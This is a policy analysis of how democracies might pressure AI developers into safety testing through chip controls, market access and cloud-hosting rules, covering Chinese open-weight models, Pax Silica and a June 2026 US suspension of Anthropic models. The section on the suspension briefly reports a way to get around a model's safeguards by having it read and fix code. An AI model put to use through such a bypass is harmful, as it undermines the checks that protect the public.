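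Chinese developers also differ in how much they depend on foreign revenue. MiniMax, which makes chatbot and video apps, reported before its Hong Kong stock market listing that more than 70% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2025 came from outside mainland China. Z.ai earned most of its revenue in China. Control over market access would therefore give a coalition some leverage over MiniMax but very little over Z.ai.

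### Chinese models and the open-weight lag

No one has measured Chinese models' share of AI use worldwide. The most common substitute is traffic on OpenRouter. *Tug-of-War*, an AI Central newsletter article, reports that Chinese models' share of the tokens used by American firms on OpenRouter rose from roughly 11% before February 2026 to over 30% in a typical week, with a peak of 46%.

These numbers probably overstate the Chinese share of the whole American market. They exclude companies that buy directly from OpenAI or through Amazon's cloud, and developers who use OpenRouter can easily switch to whatever is cheapest. But they also exclude companies that run Chinese open-weight models on their own machines.

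Shares of tokens also differ from shares of spending, because Chinese models are cheaper. According to AI Central, the leading ones cost 60% to 90% less than the best American models. If Chinese models handled 30% of the tokens at a quarter of the American price, they would receive about 10% of the money. American developers could therefore lose a good deal of traffic before they lost much revenue.

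The next measurement is how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. The research group Epoch AI combines results from many tests into one capability score, then counts the months between the release of a leading model and the release of the first rival to match its score. In October 2025 it estimated that open-weight models were about three months behind on average. In January 2026 it estimated that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. The two figures differ partly because some of the best open-weight models in that period were American, notably Meta's Llama series.

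An earlier Epoch study, from 2024, put the open-weight lag at between five and 22 months, depending on the test. The three estimates vary with the method used, leave out unreleased models, and predate the models released in the summer of 2026. A model trained to do well on public tests may also look closer to the frontier than it is.

Chinese developers' lag limits how long safety tests can delay a release before customers turn to untested models. Suppose a coalition holds a closed model back for three months. The model still reaches the market four months ahead of its Chinese rivals if they lag by seven months, but the delay uses up the whole lead if they lag by only three. A coalition that wants thorough tests therefore has good reason to start them during training, when they need not delay the release.

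### Chips and the machines that make them

Democracies have much more control over AI developers' supplies than over their sales. American companies design most of the chips used to train frontier models. Anthropic, for example, trains on chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, according to IANS. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. Two South Korean companies and one American company supply nearly all the fast memory that AI chips need.

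In 2019, Taiwan had 92% of the world's factory capacity for the most advanced chips, those with circuits smaller than 10 nanometres, and South Korea had the remaining 8%, according to a 2021 study by Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association. New factories in Arizona have since given the United States a share, but Anthropic still warns investors in its prospectus about the concentration in Taiwan.

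In May 2025, Epoch AI estimated that about three quarters of the computing power in its database of large AI clusters was in the United States and 15% was in China. The database covered only 10% to 20% of the world total, and Chinese companies had become more secretive about their hardware, so the estimate of China's share may be too low.

Without the United States, a coalition would still have ASML, the South Korean memory makers and perhaps Taiwan. It could use these to hurt China, but it could hardly use them against American developers. Cutting off the Taiwanese factories that make Nvidia's chips would also leave Europe's data centres short of chips, and Taiwan depends on Washington for its defence. The United States also claims legal authority over many foreign products made with American technology, including some chip-making machines. Washington can block more of the international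 supply chain than any other government.

### Have chip controls held China back?

The United States first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and has changed the rules several times since. The best evidence that the restrictions matter comes from DeepSeek, whose founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips rather than money. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had delayed a new model after failing to train it on chips from Huawei, the main Chinese supplier.

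DeepSeek also provides the best evidence on the other side. It trained its V3 model, which came close to the leading American models of late 2024, on only 2,048 Nvidia chips. But these were H800s, which Nvidia had designed to satisfy the 2022 rules and which Washington banned a year later. V3 shows that Chinese engineers can do a great deal with limited hardware, but not that stricter controls would fail.

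Smuggling weakens the controls by an unknown amount. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The effect could range from almost nothing at the low end to enough chips for a very large training run at the high end. Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department released a rule to stop companies headquartered in China from accessing advanced American chips through data centres in third countries, according to *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact* (Tseng, 2026).

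Epoch's seven-month gap doesn't show whether the export controls work, because American developers also have more money and had a head start. The controls have probably slowed Chinese developers, but nobody can say by how many months. They have also given Beijing a reason to fund a domestic chip industry, and each Chinese chip that works well enough slightly reduces the democracies' leverage.

Washington has not used chip exports to obtain safety commitments. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the proceeds, but he did not ask for safety tests in return.

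### What companies have done in Europe

European rules have already changed several AI products or kept them off the market.

| Product | What the company did | Area of law | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, 2023 | OpenAI blocked users in Italy for four weeks | Data protection | It returned with age checks and a way to keep personal data out of training |
| Google's Bard, 2023 | Google launched it in the EU two months later than in most of the world | Data protection | It arrived with more information and controls for users |
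| Meta AI, 2024 | Meta postponed the launch of its assistant | Data protection | It arrived in March 2025 with fewer features |
| Apple Intelligence, 2024 | Apple held it back from iPhones in the EU | Competition | It arrived five months after the American launch |
| Llama 3.2 image models, 2024 | Meta refused to license them to people and companies based in the EU | Meta blamed unpredictable regulation | Meta kept the exclusion for Llama 4 in 2025 |

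Four of the five products eventually reached European users, which suggests that large companies would rather adapt than abandon Europe. But companies may exaggerate regulation's role in the delays. The update that brought Apple Intelligence to European iPhones also added French, German, Italian and Spanish, so translation work may explain some of the delay.

None of these cases concerned a dangerous capability. Adding an age check or a privacy setting is a minor change compared with holding back a company's best model, so the table is weak evidence of how a developer would react to a failed safety test. Developers' responses to the voluntary code under the AI Act provide a little more evidence. Meta refused to sign the code, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security and complained that other parts would harm innovation.

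The US government has threatened countries that regulate its technology companies. In February 2025 Trump ordered officials to consider tariffs in response to foreign digital taxes and rules. In August he also threatened to restrict exports of American chips to countries that kept such measures. In December his trade negotiators named European companies that might face fees or restrictions in return, including the software maker SAP and the French AI developer Mistral.

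The results so far are mixed. Canada dropped its digital services tax in June 2025, just before the first payments were due, after Trump broke off trade talks over it. But the European Commission fined Google €2.95 billion that September and the social network X €120 million in December. The EU can evidently withstand some pressure when its own laws are at stake. A smaller country that tried to enforce AI rules by itself would probably back down, as Canada did.

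### Pax Silica and the San Francisco Declaration

The United States already leads an AI coalition, Pax Silica, but its purpose is to protect supplies. The State Department launched it in December 2025 to secure chips, critical minerals, energy and advanced manufacturing. Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, counts 24 countries plus the European Union and Taiwan in the group after its second summit in June 2026. He relays criticism that the group is non-binding and unfocused and leaves out Canada and Mexico, but still considers it important.

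Pax Silica's members include the UAE, Qatar and Kazakhstan, so it is not strictly a coalition of democracies. Its architect, the State Department official Jacob Helberg, did not design it to regulate developers. In remarks published by the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, he presents it as part of a race to produce the best technology, make American-led systems the global default and secure supply chains. At the June summit, 35 governments signed a separate statement on AI opportunity. Helberg said the statement was based on the idea that governments should not view AI "primarily through the lens of restriction", according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026).

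Washington has also considered making membership exclusive. *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, describes a draft State Department letter warning those 35 governments that they cannot combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The draft does not mention China, but a US official told Reuters that any country that joined Beijing's rival organisation would be shut out. Kazakhstan is the only country known to belong to both. The draft was undated, and Reuters could not establish when or in what form Washington would send it.

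The letter's condition concerns loyalty. A government could meet it without regulating any developer, while one with strict safety laws would fail if it also joined China's organisation. In Global Times' *US AI take‑sides draft fuels tech split, a futile geopolitical gamble*, Li Yong of the China Society for WTO Studies said that Washington wanted to divide the AI world with a "digital curtain". Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper, but some American partners might share his worry. A country that had to choose sides would find it harder to join safety work that included Beijing.

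The San Francisco Declaration, which the United States and nine partners signed on 15 November 2026, goes further into detail. The full text, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), mainly defines what the signatories want to protect:

- Sensitive technologies are goods, software, materials and knowledge essential to AI supply chains. They qualify if "hostile actors" could gain a significant military, intelligence or economic advantage by acquiring them, or if their unauthorised transfer or misuse could seriously threaten the signatories' security.
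- Critical infrastructure means the ports, communications, energy systems and digital platforms on which those supply chains depend.

The word "misuse" is the closest the text comes to AI safety. A model that helped a terrorist make a pathogen could fit the definition. But the signatories do not promise to test such a model, report accidents involving it or stop its developer from releasing it. They agree to cooperate in enforcing their "respective policies", so each government keeps the rules it already has.

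The declaration thus imposes no safety duties, but it could become useful for safety later. The State Department has proposed five working groups, including one on AI security and resilience, where officials could begin to compare safety tests if their governments wanted them to. Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to sign the following week, according to Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026). Their entry would put the Netherlands, home of ASML, and the Commission, the AI Act's main enforcer, in the same group as the United States. But tying chip supplies to safety tests would need Washington's consent, and Helberg's view of restrictions suggests that it would refuse.

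### The June suspension

America's partners learned in June 2026 how quickly they could lose access to American models. At 5:21 pm Washington time on 12 June, Anthropic received a government order to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the order covered foreigners inside the United States and the company's foreign employees. In response, Anthropic switched off both models for everyone. It asked Amazon's cloud service to revoke access for "all users in all regions", according to LBC (2026).

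Anthropic says the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had heard of a way to get around Fable's safeguards by asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. Anthropic argues that other public models could find the same minor flaws, and that applying this standard to the whole industry would stop almost every new release. Anthropic was defending its own product, and the government may have known more than it disclosed. Whether or not the order was justified, no foreign government took part in the decision.

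British users lost access to Fable even though Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test its safeguards before the launch. At the Pax Silica summit on 25 June, guests signed a statement on AI opportunity while the suspension still barred them from using two of America's most advanced models. A State Department representative told The National that American dominance and the protection of critical technologies "are not mutually exclusive".

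The Commerce Department relaxed the controls on Fable on 30 June. Its secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026). *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Washington had also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

The order let one government stop two frontier models within hours, far faster than any European fine would take effect. A coalition that includes the United States would have this power, but the other members would depend on Washington, which can use it against them without notice. A coalition without the United States could face serious retaliation. If the EU tried to exclude an American model that failed its tests, Washington could withhold models that had passed.

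The suspension also had a commercial cost. AI Central links the suspension to the growing use of Chinese models on OpenRouter and cites Lindy, an American start-up that moved all its traffic to DeepSeek during those weeks. The suspension cannot explain the whole increase, because American firms had been using more Chinese models since February and the low prices would attract customers anyway. Still, customers who fear losing access to American models have a reason to keep an open-weight alternative ready.

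### Can market rules reach open-weight models?

The main objection to a market coalition is that anyone can download an open-weight model, even where its developer may not sell it. In January 2025, for example, the Italian data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, after the company told the regulator that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The app disappeared from Italian app stores, but the model remained on Hugging Face, and an Italian company could lawfully run it on its own computers or rent it from an American host.

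In a separate case, however, which Italy's competition authority closed in January 2026, DeepSeek agreed to warn users more clearly that its answers might be false. That was an easy concession, but it shows that a Chinese developer of open-weight models may negotiate with a foreign regulator when it wants to offer its own app in that country.

Supporters of market rules reply that most people do not run the largest models themselves. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at four bits each, takes up 500 gigabytes. An Nvidia H100 chip holds 80 gigabytes, so the model needs at least seven chips and in practice an eight-chip server, which costs about $250,000 at 2025 prices. Most businesses would rather pay a cloud provider. A coalition could forbid cloud providers from hosting untested models, as MacCarthy proposes for the United States, and it could require banks, hospitals and public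 agencies to use tested ones.

Such rules could work well against ordinary commercial use. A cloud company is easy to locate and has assets and a reputation to protect, and AWS showed in the June suspension that it can withdraw a model from every region at once. A European bank is unlikely to risk its licence to save money on tokens. If enough hosts and business customers obeyed, a Chinese developer that wanted foreign revenue would have a reason to submit its model for testing, even if it published the weights.

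The rules would be much less effective against criminals. A gang planning cyberattacks could buy a server or rent one in a country outside the coalition, and would not care whether the model had a certificate. Evading the rules is also getting easier. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that a single high-end gaming chip could run open models as capable as the best models of six to 12 months earlier. At that pace, a home computer could soon do what now requires a rented server, and no hosting company would be able to stop the gang by refusing service.

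Rules for hosts and users therefore work mainly by giving developers a reason to test before they publish. A developer with few foreign customers, or one whose government pays its costs, could still ignore the rules.

The Straits Times reports that Beijing is considering limits on foreign access to some of China's leading models. If China kept its most capable models closed, fewer dangerous weights would circulate, and foreign users would have to reach those models through a company that a coalition could regulate. But Beijing would be acting for its own security reasons, and it could reverse the policy whenever cheap open models seemed more useful again.

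Even then, American companies would be another source of open-weight models, and many American businesses want to keep access to the Chinese ones. According to AI Central, 179 start-ups signed a letter in July 2026 asking the White House to preserve that access, and Nvidia, Meta and Microsoft joined an open letter that month defending open development in general. A coalition that included the United States could regulate the largest hosts, but it would first have to overcome opposition from some of the most influential companies in its own industry.
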